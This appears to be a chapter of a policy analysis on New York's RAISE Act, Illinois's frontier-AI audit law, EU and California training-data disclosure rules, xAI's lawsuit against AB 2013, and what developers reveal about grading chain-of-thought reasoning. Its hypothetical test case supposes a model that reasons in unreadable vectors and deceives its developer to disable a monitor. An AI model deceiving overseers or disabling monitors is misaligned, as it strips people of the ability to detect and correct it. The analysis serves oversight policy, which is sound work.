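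## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit requirement

New York's law on frontier models requires almost the same public documents as California's SB 53, so a developer can comply without describing its training method. California's Legislature would have to amend SB 53 to require that description, but a New York state office can write rules and may be able to require it without new legislation. Illinois requires similar documents, and from 2028 large frontier developers must also pay for an independent audit every year.

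### The two versions of the RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk, her approval was conditional on the legislature passing amendments they had already agreed. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amending bill, S8828, repealed the whole text and substituted one modelled on SB 53. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. (The December text was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it, so it seems to have been in force for about a week in March.)

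Law firms' summaries of the Act are not always reliable. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists an audit duty and a start date of 1 July 2027, but neither version of the Act contains either one. The firm cites an earlier print of the bill than the one Hochul signed, which may explain the errors. The table below compares the December text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) with the text of S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026).

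| Subject | December 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Main public documents | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework and transparency report |
| Unredacted version | Officials could request it | Developer keeps it for five years, with no specific right for officials to see it |
| Detailed test records | Developer had to keep them, with no specific right for officials to see them | No specific duty to keep them |
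| Risk from internal use | Most internal use counted as deployment and needed a protocol | Developer sends the state a summary every three months |
| Description of the training method | No | No |
| Power to add reporting duties by rule | No | Yes, though its extent is unclear |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

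The December text did not require developers to explain how they had trained their frontier models, although its stated subject was "the training and use" of such models. The safety and security protocol had to cover safeguards and cybersecurity and describe in detail how the developer tested for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including whether the model could evade the developer's control.

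A developer could remove trade secrets from the published protocol, but the Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services could request a copy "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". An official who read that copy would probably have learned whether the developer relied on monitoring the model's chain of thought, and could then have asked whether the developer had scored the chain of thought during training. Under the March text, the Attorney General would need to use general investigative powers to get the unredacted material, as in California.

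The December text also banned developers from knowingly making materially misleading omissions in their documents. A developer that described its monitor at length but deliberately left out that it had scored the model's reasoning during training might have broken this rule. The March text bans only false or misleading statements, so the state would have to show that the omission made one of the developer's statements misleading.

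Developers had to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure, and keep the records until five years after the model's deployment ended. But the text gave neither officials nor third parties a right to see them. Even complete test records would not have shown what training rewarded.

The two versions also cover different models and events. The December text counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, unless the company was using it to train, develop or evaluate a model or to comply with the law. The March text counts only making the model available to a third party. The December text also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The March text has no such provision, which leaves the same gap for distilled models as SB 53.

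Officials would therefore have learned more about safety measures under the December text. The March text may be more useful for learning about training methods because it lets the state make rules, but only if the state uses that power.

### What New York adds to California's requirements

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical, so a developer can use the same documents for both. The states differ mainly in what they receive and what they can do with it.

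New York has created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in its Department of Financial Services. Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with DIGIT before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's names, offices, major owners and contact people. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the reported information materially changes. It must also pay a share of DIGIT's costs. DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have filed. One contact must be responsible for receiving DIGIT's questions, but the Act does not expressly require the company to answer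 them. The European Commission has a much stronger power to demand information under Article 91 of the AI Act.

Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The report has the same four entries as in California and does not have to explain the cause. New York officials will learn of incidents sooner, but developers will have had less time to find out whether the model's training caused them. A developer may amend its report if it learns more, but the Act does not require it to.

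The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but $3 million for each later one. Penalties apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $2 billion, $3 million is 0.15% of that total.

New York also lets officials share more. DIGIT can send incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. SB 53's sharing provision does not mention the summaries. If a company told DIGIT that its staff were using a model whose reasoning nobody could read, DIGIT could tell another agency, perhaps even one in another state. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing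 this information through an existing platform for financial regulators. The public cannot obtain these reports through the state's freedom of information law.

From 2028, DIGIT must also send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report. Besides anonymised information about incidents, the report can include anything DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as it does not compromise trade secrets or security. DIGIT could therefore tell legislators that several companies had started to train models to reason without words. California's annual report covers only incidents, so the Office of Emergency Services has no comparable way to report such a trend.

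New York lacks SB 53's useful protections for whistleblowers, but the state attorney general's office has still encouraged people in the AI industry to submit complaints. Attorney General Letitia James also announced a new unit on 17 November 2026 that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports both developments.

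### The portal and guidance of November 2026

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large frontier developers that operate in the state must register by 1 January 2027. They will use the portal to send incident reports, and members of the public can report suspected incidents to DIGIT.

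Guidance from the Department of Financial Services sets a more precise deadline for the summaries of internal use, which are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A developer can ask for a different schedule, but DIGIT has to agree to it. In California, the developer sets its own alternative schedule and only has to tell the state.

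The RAISE Act sets a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus the fees owed, for companies that fail to register, after notice and a hearing. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against such companies. A year's delay would cost $365,000 before fees. The Act also prohibits a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement, which would be a more serious problem for it than the penalty.

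Neither registration nor the quarterly summaries require a company to describe its training method.

### Whether DIGIT could require a description of training

Section 1429 of the RAISE Act lets DIGIT adopt rules to implement the law. The office also "may consider" further "reporting or publication requirements for information to facilitate safety and transparency". The section's examples are providing information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frameworks to the office.

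The provision is better read as allowing DIGIT to adopt extra requirements if it determines that they would promote safety and transparency in line with the law's purpose. A company could argue that DIGIT may only consider such requirements and that the legislature would have to impose them. But an office does not need statutory authority to consider a policy, so that reading would give the provision almost no effect. The provision also appears under the heading "Rulemaking authority", directly after the power to adopt rules.

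Information about training would probably qualify. The list of three examples is expressly open-ended, and the power would be pointless if DIGIT could require only what the Act already does. In its findings, the legislature also called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" to give government and the public timely and accurate information, and said that the information some developers provide voluntarily is not consistent and sufficient. The strongest objection is that the legislature listed the contents of the transparency report and left training out. A company could add that the three examples concern incidents and safety documents, not a technical account of how it makes its product.

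The legal risk would depend on how much information DIGIT asked for. The law is about catastrophic risk, so DIGIT would struggle to defend a rule that required every detail of a company's training. It could more easily justify asking the two questions missing from the EU's Model Documentation Form: whether training scored the model's reasoning, and how far the model can reason without readable text. Both factors affect whether anyone can detect a model trying to evade control, which is one of the catastrophic risks in the Act.

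DIGIT could ask for these answers in confidence, require companies to publish them, or combine the two, with short public answers and a longer account for officials. The EU's power to amend Annexes XI and XII is less flexible because it only changes what authorities and downstream providers receive.

If DIGIT wrote such a rule, it would have to deal with trade secrets. The Act lets developers redact documents they publish under its section on frameworks and transparency reports, but that permission would not clearly extend to a separate requirement under Section 1429. The exemption from freedom of information requests lists incident reports and assessments of internal use, but not other filings. DIGIT could write its own redaction rule. Without one, a company would have a stronger case against the requirement.

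DIGIT could also ask about training on the registration form, because Section 1428 requires a disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office". A company that later changed its training method would then have to renew its statement, because the information it had reported would have materially changed. DIGIT would therefore learn about new methods as companies adopt them, instead of waiting for the form due every two years. But the Act itself lists only information about the company's identity, ownership and contacts, so a court might decide that the form cannot include a question about training.

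The easiest rule to defend would cover incidents, since Section 1429 gives post-incident information as an example. DIGIT could require a follow-up report explaining whether training contributed to the incident. Such a report would have been useful after the break-ins of summer 2026, but the rule would reveal nothing about a new training method until something had gone wrong.

DIGIT does not appear to have proposed a rule on training methods. National Law Review's guide, written after the portal opened, lists no such requirement among the duties companies should prepare for. Hochul has suggested that the state might require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler. She also plans to explore more ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, CBS News reported in *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. Neither idea specifically concerns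 how developers train their models.

### What an Illinois auditor may see

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the act follows the California and New York laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers.

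The audits start later than the other duties. A large frontier developer must hire an auditor starting 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Each year, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal compliance controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, it may have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, which cannot depend on the audit's result.

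McDermott explains that the developer must give the auditor access to what is reasonably necessary for the audit. Whether this includes training records should therefore depend on what the auditor is checking. The audit tests compliance with the Act, which, like the other state laws, requires frameworks and risk assessments. An auditor would have trouble justifying a request to see how a reward was calculated if no legal duty or company promise depends on that calculation.

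A developer might promise in its framework that training will never score the model's chain of thought. If the law requires the developer to follow its framework, as California's and New York's do, the auditor has to check whether it kept this promise. Asking the training team would not be enough, since staff can miss accidental scoring, as Anthropic's did. The auditor would have good grounds to request random samples of the inputs to the reward calculation.

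The assessment of internal controls could be even more useful. The auditor could ask how the company would know if it had broken the promise. If nobody regularly looked at samples, the auditor could report that as a weakness even if it found no error. The company could then fix its checks before it trained the next model.

If the developer promises in its framework only to "monitor models for dangerous behaviour", the auditor might ask to see the monitor and the evidence that it works, and so learn that the model reasons in vectors. But the auditor would have less reason to ask what training rewarded. A developer that says nothing about training in its framework can probably keep most of its training records out of the audit.

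Computation is a partial exception. The auditor may need to check whether a model exceeds the legal threshold for computation, and New York and California count reinforcement learning toward the total. If Illinois does too, the auditor could learn how much reinforcement learning a model went through, the figure OpenAI withheld from Redwood Research's reviewer. For a model far above the threshold, the company could argue that the auditor doesn't need a breakdown because the total is not in dispute.

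The Act also requires developers to publish audit results, according to LegiScan's summary, but it exempts some information from freedom of information requests. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers added protections for proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns. The public is therefore more likely to read the auditor's conclusions than the records behind them.

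Even a short conclusion from a competent auditor that training had not scored a model's chain of thought would give an alignment researcher better evidence than the developer's own word. But the audit would cover this only if the developer had promised it. Audits also give developers a stronger reason to keep their frameworks vague, because an auditor will check each promise every year and, according to Rewind 93.5, the Attorney General can seek up to $3 million per violation.

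California also adopted two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. Such rules can make auditors' work more trustworthy, but an auditor will learn about a training method only if it falls within the scope of the audit.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

Congress could still preempt much of this by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Federal and state politicians were already arguing over who should regulate AI when Hochul signed the December text (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). President Trump's executive order against state AI regulation put political and legal pressure on the states but did not itself override their laws, as Kilpatrick pointed out in early 2026.

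On 27 November 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring still expected the RAISE Act to take effect on 1 January. The firm describes the laws of New York, California and Illinois as a de facto national standard for reporting on safety and incidents. It also reports that large new majorities in Congress are promising federal legislation on AI, which could override the state laws, add to them, or set a minimum that states may exceed.

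Preemption would have little immediate effect on disclosure of training methods, because none of the three state laws directly requires companies to describe them. New York would lose more in the long run if Congress copied the existing transparency report requirement into federal law and barred states from requiring anything else, because DIGIT could no longer use Section 1429 to add a question about training. A federal law that gave a national office a similar power would avoid that problem, and the office could ask the same question of companies in every state.

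Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT can let developers report incidents under an equivalent or stricter federal standard, though they must send the state copies of their reports. This option does not apply to transparency reports or summaries of internal use.

### The test case in New York and Illinois

If some of the company's staff work in New York and start using the new model there on 1 March 2027, the company must have registered by that date, or by 1 January if it is already developing the model partly in New York. The registration gives DIGIT the company's owners and contact details, but no information about the vectors.

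The first quarter ends on 31 March, so the first summary of risk from internal use is due by 30 April. California should receive its first summary by about June. The New York summary would cover only one month of use, and the company could write this:

> We assessed the risks of using our new model for programming and research inside the company. The model has no access to sensitive systems, and automated tools check its activity. We judge the risk of catastrophic harm to be low.

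A more candid company would add that nobody can read most of the model's reasoning. DIGIT could share that disclosure with the Attorney General and mention the general problem in its first annual report in 2028. If the company had no staff and did no development in New York, the summaries would not be due until after it started selling the model there on 1 September.

If the model deceived the company in May to disable a monitor, and the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, the company would have 72 hours to report the incident to DIGIT. The report could be a few plain sentences that don't mention the loop.

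On 1 September, the company can publish the same transparency report it uses in California. Under the December text, it would probably have needed a safety protocol by 1 March, when staff began using the model for ordinary work. The Attorney General could then have requested a nearly unredacted copy, with a detailed account of how the company tested whether the model could evade its control. A company that relied on a classifier for vectors would have struggled to write that account without revealing that its model reasons in vectors.

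If the company also falls under the Illinois law, it must hire an auditor starting 1 January 2028, four months after the model went on sale. The auditor would have reason to ask for the classifier's test results if the company promised in its framework to test it. If the company promised only "appropriate monitoring", the auditor would have to judge what is appropriate, and the company could dispute any request to see what training rewarded.

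For the variant with 6×10^25 operations, New York does not require a transparency report on the model, and it requires summaries only if the company has another model above the threshold. DIGIT could not fix this with a rule on training methods, because the statute itself defines a frontier model. DIGIT could use its annual report to recommend a change, but the first report is not due until 2028, when the model will already have been on sale for months.

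## Laws that require disclosure of training data

The smaller model in the test case, which took 6×10^25 operations to train, does not need a transparency report in California or New York. Its developer must still publish information about the training data, because EU and California laws require this for models well below 10^26 operations. Anyone, including independent alignment researchers, can read what companies publish under these laws. But the laws cover only training data, so developers don't have to disclose under them what behavior they rewarded during training.

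### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, open models included, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. Providers must fill in the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers data from every stage, including alignment and fine-tuning, but the amount of detail depends on where the data came from:

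- **Public datasets:** the provider names and links to each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images.
- **Websites it scraped:** it names its crawlers, gives the months of collection, and lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
- **Content licensed from rightsholders:** it discloses only that it has licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video.
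- **Other private datasets:** it names those that are already publicly known and describes the rest in general terms.
- **User data:** it discloses whether it trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other products.

The AI Office is entitled to know, through the Model Documentation Form, how much training data was used, to two significant figures. The public learns only whether the training text contained fewer than 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), between 1 billion and 10 trillion, a range that spans a factor of 10,000, or more than 10 trillion. Providers also don't have to publish the exact mix of sources, so a reader can't tell whether mathematics problems made up a thousandth of the data or a third.

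The summary is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. A provider that later trains the model on more data must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change. The Commission asked for missing summaries in its August 2026 requests.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 requires developers that offer Californians a generative AI system, meaning one that produces text, images or other content, to post a summary of its training data on their websites. Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

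According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary must cover 12 topics. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serves the system's purpose, the number of data points, copyright and licences, personal information, any cleaning of the data, and the dates of collection and first use. Developers must also disclose whether they used synthetic data (data generated by an AI model).

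AB 2013 has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open models. It also covers updates, including retraining, that materially change what a system does or how well it performs. A company that retrained its chatbot to reason in vectors might have to revise its AB 2013 statement even if SB 53 did not require a new transparency report. The revised statement would have to describe any new training data, but not the vectors.

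Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that the statute does not define how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. The statute also has no penalty of its own, so the Attorney General would probably have to enforce it through the unfair competition law, which he is also using against OpenAI.

### Clues about the training method

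In the synthetic data section of the EU summary, a provider must report when it trained a model directly on another model's outputs. The template's examples are distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. The provider must name any general-purpose model on the market that it used this way and give some information about others, including its own unreleased models. A company that avoids an SB 53 transparency report by selling only a distilled model would therefore still have to disclose in the EU that it trained that model on another model's outputs.

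If a provider reports using AI feedback, readers know that another model's evaluations influenced the reward. But the provider does not have to disclose what that model evaluated, so readers can't tell whether it scored the chain of thought.

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers may be even less visible in a provider's disclosure. The provider of the model that learned to solve riddles would have to account for the riddles. But the program that gave a point for "coffee bean" is not data, and the model learned from its own attempts, not another model's. The provider could arguably complete the whole template without mentioning reinforcement learning.

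| Subject | EU summary | AB 2013 statement | What a reader might infer about the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of other models | Names of models on the market, some information on others | Whether the developer used synthetic data | In the EU, which model acted as teacher or grader |
| People's ratings or examples | General description | Covered as a source of data | That human judgement shaped the model |
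| Purpose of the data | No entry | How the data serves the system's purpose | Which skills the developer trained for |
| Processing of the data | Copyright opt-outs and removal of illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data | What the developer wanted the model not to learn |

OpenAI's AB 2013 statement discloses very little. According to Popular AI, OpenAI groups the data for its systems into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates its first collection to around 2018. A reader can infer that people wrote examples or judged answers and that some models learned from AI-generated material, both of which are ordinary practice. The categories don't show which OpenAI model learned from which data, what the human trainers preferred, or what any reward measured. They would not help a researcher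 find out whether GPT-6 Astra has a loop. Sokhansanj considers both OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements general, particularly OpenAI's.

In the test case, the company must publish both documents by 1 September 2027, regardless of the size of the model it sells. Suppose its engineers had an older model write out its reasoning, then trained the new model to carry out the same steps in vectors instead of text. The company would have to report the older model under synthetic data in its EU summary. It could write the same entry for an ordinary model trained to copy the written reasoning, so even a complete and accurate list of the data would not show which kind of model the company had trained.

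### Why data became public and methods did not

Copyright holders had a legal right that was hard to enforce without information about training data. A novelist who doesn't know whether a company trained on her books can hardly sue it or ask for payment. In early 2025, the law firm Slaughter and May wrote that rightsholders had long pressed for more transparency while developers had become more reluctant to provide it. Under recital 107 of the AI Act, the summary of training data is meant to help people with legitimate interests, "including copyright holders", to enforce their rights. The recital calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed".

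For each entry in the template, the Commission required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law. It deliberately protected from disclosure "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". A newspaper can look for its website in a list of domain names, and someone worried about privacy can learn whether a company trained on its users' conversations. A description of the reward used in training would not help either enforce a right.

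The Commission cites the freedom of scientific research and expects the summaries to help academics evaluate a model's limitations and the risks of its data. But freedom of research mainly protects researchers from interference and does not obviously entitle them to a company's records. The Commission did not use it to justify an entry on training methods.

Copyright was less of a motive for California's law, AB 2013. According to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, the drafters wanted to help consumers and the public identify and reduce risks from AI. That aim could also justify publishing training methods.

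### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It then asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law during the case. The company set out its arguments in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

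The trade-secret argument relies on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. Trade secrets can count as property. xAI argues that a model is only as good as its data, that developers spend heavily to find sources their rivals lack, and that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap". It says publication would destroy the secret's value and that the state offers nothing in return. In a later brief, xAI added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

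California replied that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown how its own differed from its competitors', according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticising the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". OpenAI and Anthropic had already published statements without suing, which made xAI's position harder to defend. xAI has also published one, in similarly broad categories.

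The free-speech argument could affect many more laws. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and the outcome depends largely on how strictly a court examines the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that AB 2013 serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. National Law Review reports that xAI argues for this standard partly because legislators hoped the law would help people identify and mitigate bias in AI. Sokhansanj notes that AB 2013 does not require companies to report on bias.

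Bernal treated the statements as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test. On appeal, California called them "classic commercial speech" that would help consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state wants an even more lenient test from the Supreme Court case *Zauderer*, which generally allows the government to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and non-controversial information". The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that also argues for a relaxed standard.

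xAI's remaining argument is that the law is unconstitutionally vague, because developers can't tell how much detail they must give.

In the March ruling, Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports. To get an injunction, however, the company had to show that it was likely to win.

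xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and Bernal paused his own proceedings. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions in which the Ninth Circuit had upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remained in force. The appeal concerns only the temporary order, so the constitutional claims could continue whichever side wins it.

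### What the case means for a law on training methods

A company could probably make a stronger trade-secret case against publishing its training method than xAI has made about its data. The developer of the looped model could tell a court exactly what it had invented, what the work had cost and how much a rival would save by copying it. Its chances would depend on how much detail the law required. Instructions for training such a loop at scale would help a competitor a great deal, but disclosing whether any part of training scored the model's reasoning, which alignment researchers badly want to know, would help a competitor very little.

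Legislators could also weaken a takings claim by giving companies notice before they train their models. Sokhansanj explains that a taking depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably have expected confidentiality under the law at the time. AB 2013 covers systems released since 2022, more than two years before Newsom signed it. A law that covered only models trained after its passage would avoid this problem. Allowing redactions, as SB 53 does, would also weaken the claim, though a company might redact the information researchers needed.

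Confidential reporting to officials puts trade secrets at even less risk, so xAI can describe its training methods to the AI Office under the EU Code without contradicting its lawsuit.

For free speech purposes, a short factual answer about how a model was trained is much like one about its data. If the Ninth Circuit upholds AB 2013 under the lenient test, a law requiring answers about training methods would have a good chance too, but the state would need a different justification. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label. A law on training methods would require part of the recipe. xAI already argues that consumers care about how a model performs, not about technical details of its data, and that objection would be stronger against a requirement to describe the rewards used in training.

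A state could answer that businesses need to know, before they buy access to a model, whether they can monitor its reasoning. It could also argue that outside experts might find dangerous faults the developer had missed. The safety argument is the better reason for such a law, but it's more vulnerable to xAI's theory. According to Sokhansanj, xAI wants courts to confine the *Zauderer* test to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. A report written mainly for alignment researchers would do neither, so on xAI's reading the test wouldn't cover it.

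The vagueness argument and Forrest's question are both good reasons to word the duty narrowly. A duty to "describe the training method" would repeat the uncertainty about what counts as a "high-level summary". Companies would know where the duty ended, and would reveal less of their technique, if they had to state only whether training scored the chain of thought and how many steps the model can take between words.

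A broad ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law, according to legal experts in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Rashkovich, whose organisation filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that he expects the courts to side with the state. In New York, DIGIT may already have the power to require information about training. A Ninth Circuit decision would not bind federal courts there, but a company challenging such a requirement would cite it.

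## What developers publish about their training methods

None of these laws requires developers to describe their training methods publicly, so the public mostly learns what companies choose to reveal. In the latest broad survey, about half of the 13 companies disclosed their training stages and the aim of each. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published more specific information about having accidentally graded their models' reasoning.

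### How the Transparency Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores each company's flagship model on 100 questions, giving one point for each adequate public answer. Of these questions, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then object to their scores or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

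The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The drop in 2025 is hard to interpret, because the researchers wrote 55 new questions, kept only nine unchanged, and added companies such as xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each. But seven of the nine companies that were scored in both years did worse, and some stopped disclosing facts they had previously published. OpenAI, for instance, named its provider of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025.

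According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The researchers compiled the reports for six companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. Those six scored about half as much on average as the companies that wrote their own, partly because outsiders can't find information that companies haven't published.

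### What companies disclose about training

Two of the 100 questions are directly about the training method. One is whether the company discloses every stage of development, and the other is whether it clearly describes what the model was learning at each stage or how the stage changed it. These questions have changed little since earlier editions, so new wording probably explains little of the decline in answers to them.

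The paper names Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI when it reports this decline, but it is unclear whether they still disclose their training stages. Other results suggest that Meta and Anthropic do not. The researchers list stages and objectives among the information Meta no longer provides. Anthropic earned at most three of the 34 points for resources, and all three came from the 12 questions about acquiring data, on which it scored 25%. It therefore earned nothing for stages or objectives. OpenAI's published scores do not show whether it still discloses its stages.

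Seven of the 13 companies listed the abilities they targeted in post-training, and five described their model's architecture in detail. Only IBM released code that lets others train its model.

The table shows how seven of the companies scored on two relevant groups of questions. "Model information" covers a model's basic properties, its detailed architecture, any models the company derived it from, and the computation needed to run it.

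| Company and model | Total out of 100 | Model information, out of 4 | Training computation and its effects, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 4 | 9 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 1 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 3 | 4 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 3 | 2 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 0 | 1 |

(One passage in the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but the totals in the table match the changes it reports since 2024.)

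DeepSeek and Meta have low totals but do well on model information. Both released their models' weights, and people need to know a model's architecture to run it. The company in the test case could disclose as much about its model as Google or OpenAI did without mentioning the loop.

The researchers ask whether users can see a model's chain of thought, but not whether the graders used in training could see it. An alignment researcher therefore could not learn from even a perfect score whether the model's reasoning was graded during training.

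Companies gave the researchers several reasons for withholding information. Google argued that competitors could work out its approach by combining the number of operations with details of the architecture and data. Anthropic answered 27 questions by saying that the information was proprietary. These concerns are more serious for companies at the frontier than for IBM, which estimates that its model cost about $10 million to build. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions, but not that OpenAI could do so at the same commercial cost.

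Specific questions can lead companies to disclose new facts even when no law requires it. When companies first prepared reports for the Index in 2024, they published new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. Some of it was easy to give, such as a statement that a company had not used human labour to create its data, but several companies also revealed for the first time how much computation they had used for training.

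### Open releases

A company that lets people download its model may still keep its training method secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative requires for a model to count as open source.

Some developers outside the leading companies publish much more. According to Mozilla, a Swiss public consortium released its model's weights, data and training code. In September 2026, MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Horizon, a group of six models with up to 375 billion parameters. WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026) reports that the release includes weights, code, training data and methodology for all six.

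If the release is as complete as MBZUAI claims, a researcher could find the training stages in the methodology and check in the code what each stage rewarded. If the code includes the reward calculation, the researcher could also check whether a grader received the chain of thought. MBZUAI also announced some of the models' new features, including an attention design meant to improve reasoning without more computation. OpenAI, by contrast, has not confirmed the loop reported for GPT-6 Astra.

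MBZUAI has different incentives from a company that sells access to its models, so K2 Horizon is weak evidence about what OpenAI or Google would agree to publish. But it shows that a developer can document a large model in this way.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about graded reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of accidentally grading their models' chains of thought. These accounts are more useful to alignment researchers than a list of training stages, because such grading affects how far anyone can trust the models' written reasoning.

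In a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported its largest error, which exposed about 8% of the model's chains of thought. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research describes an earlier error in Opus 4.6 that exposed far fewer chains of thought, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had disclosed that error in the model's system card. Redwood also lists an earlier exposure in Claude Opus 4, which it discusses as a case of miscommunication.

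The Opus 4.6 system card shows that an honest disclosure can be incomplete. Anthropic reported the small error it had found, but a larger one in the same model had apparently gone unnoticed. A researcher who relied on the card would have greatly underestimated how much of the model's reasoning had been exposed.

OpenAI published its analysis, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, around May 2026. The company had found the accidental grading after building an automated system to look for it. The grading affected some released models but not GPT-5.5, and OpenAI still aims to avoid it.

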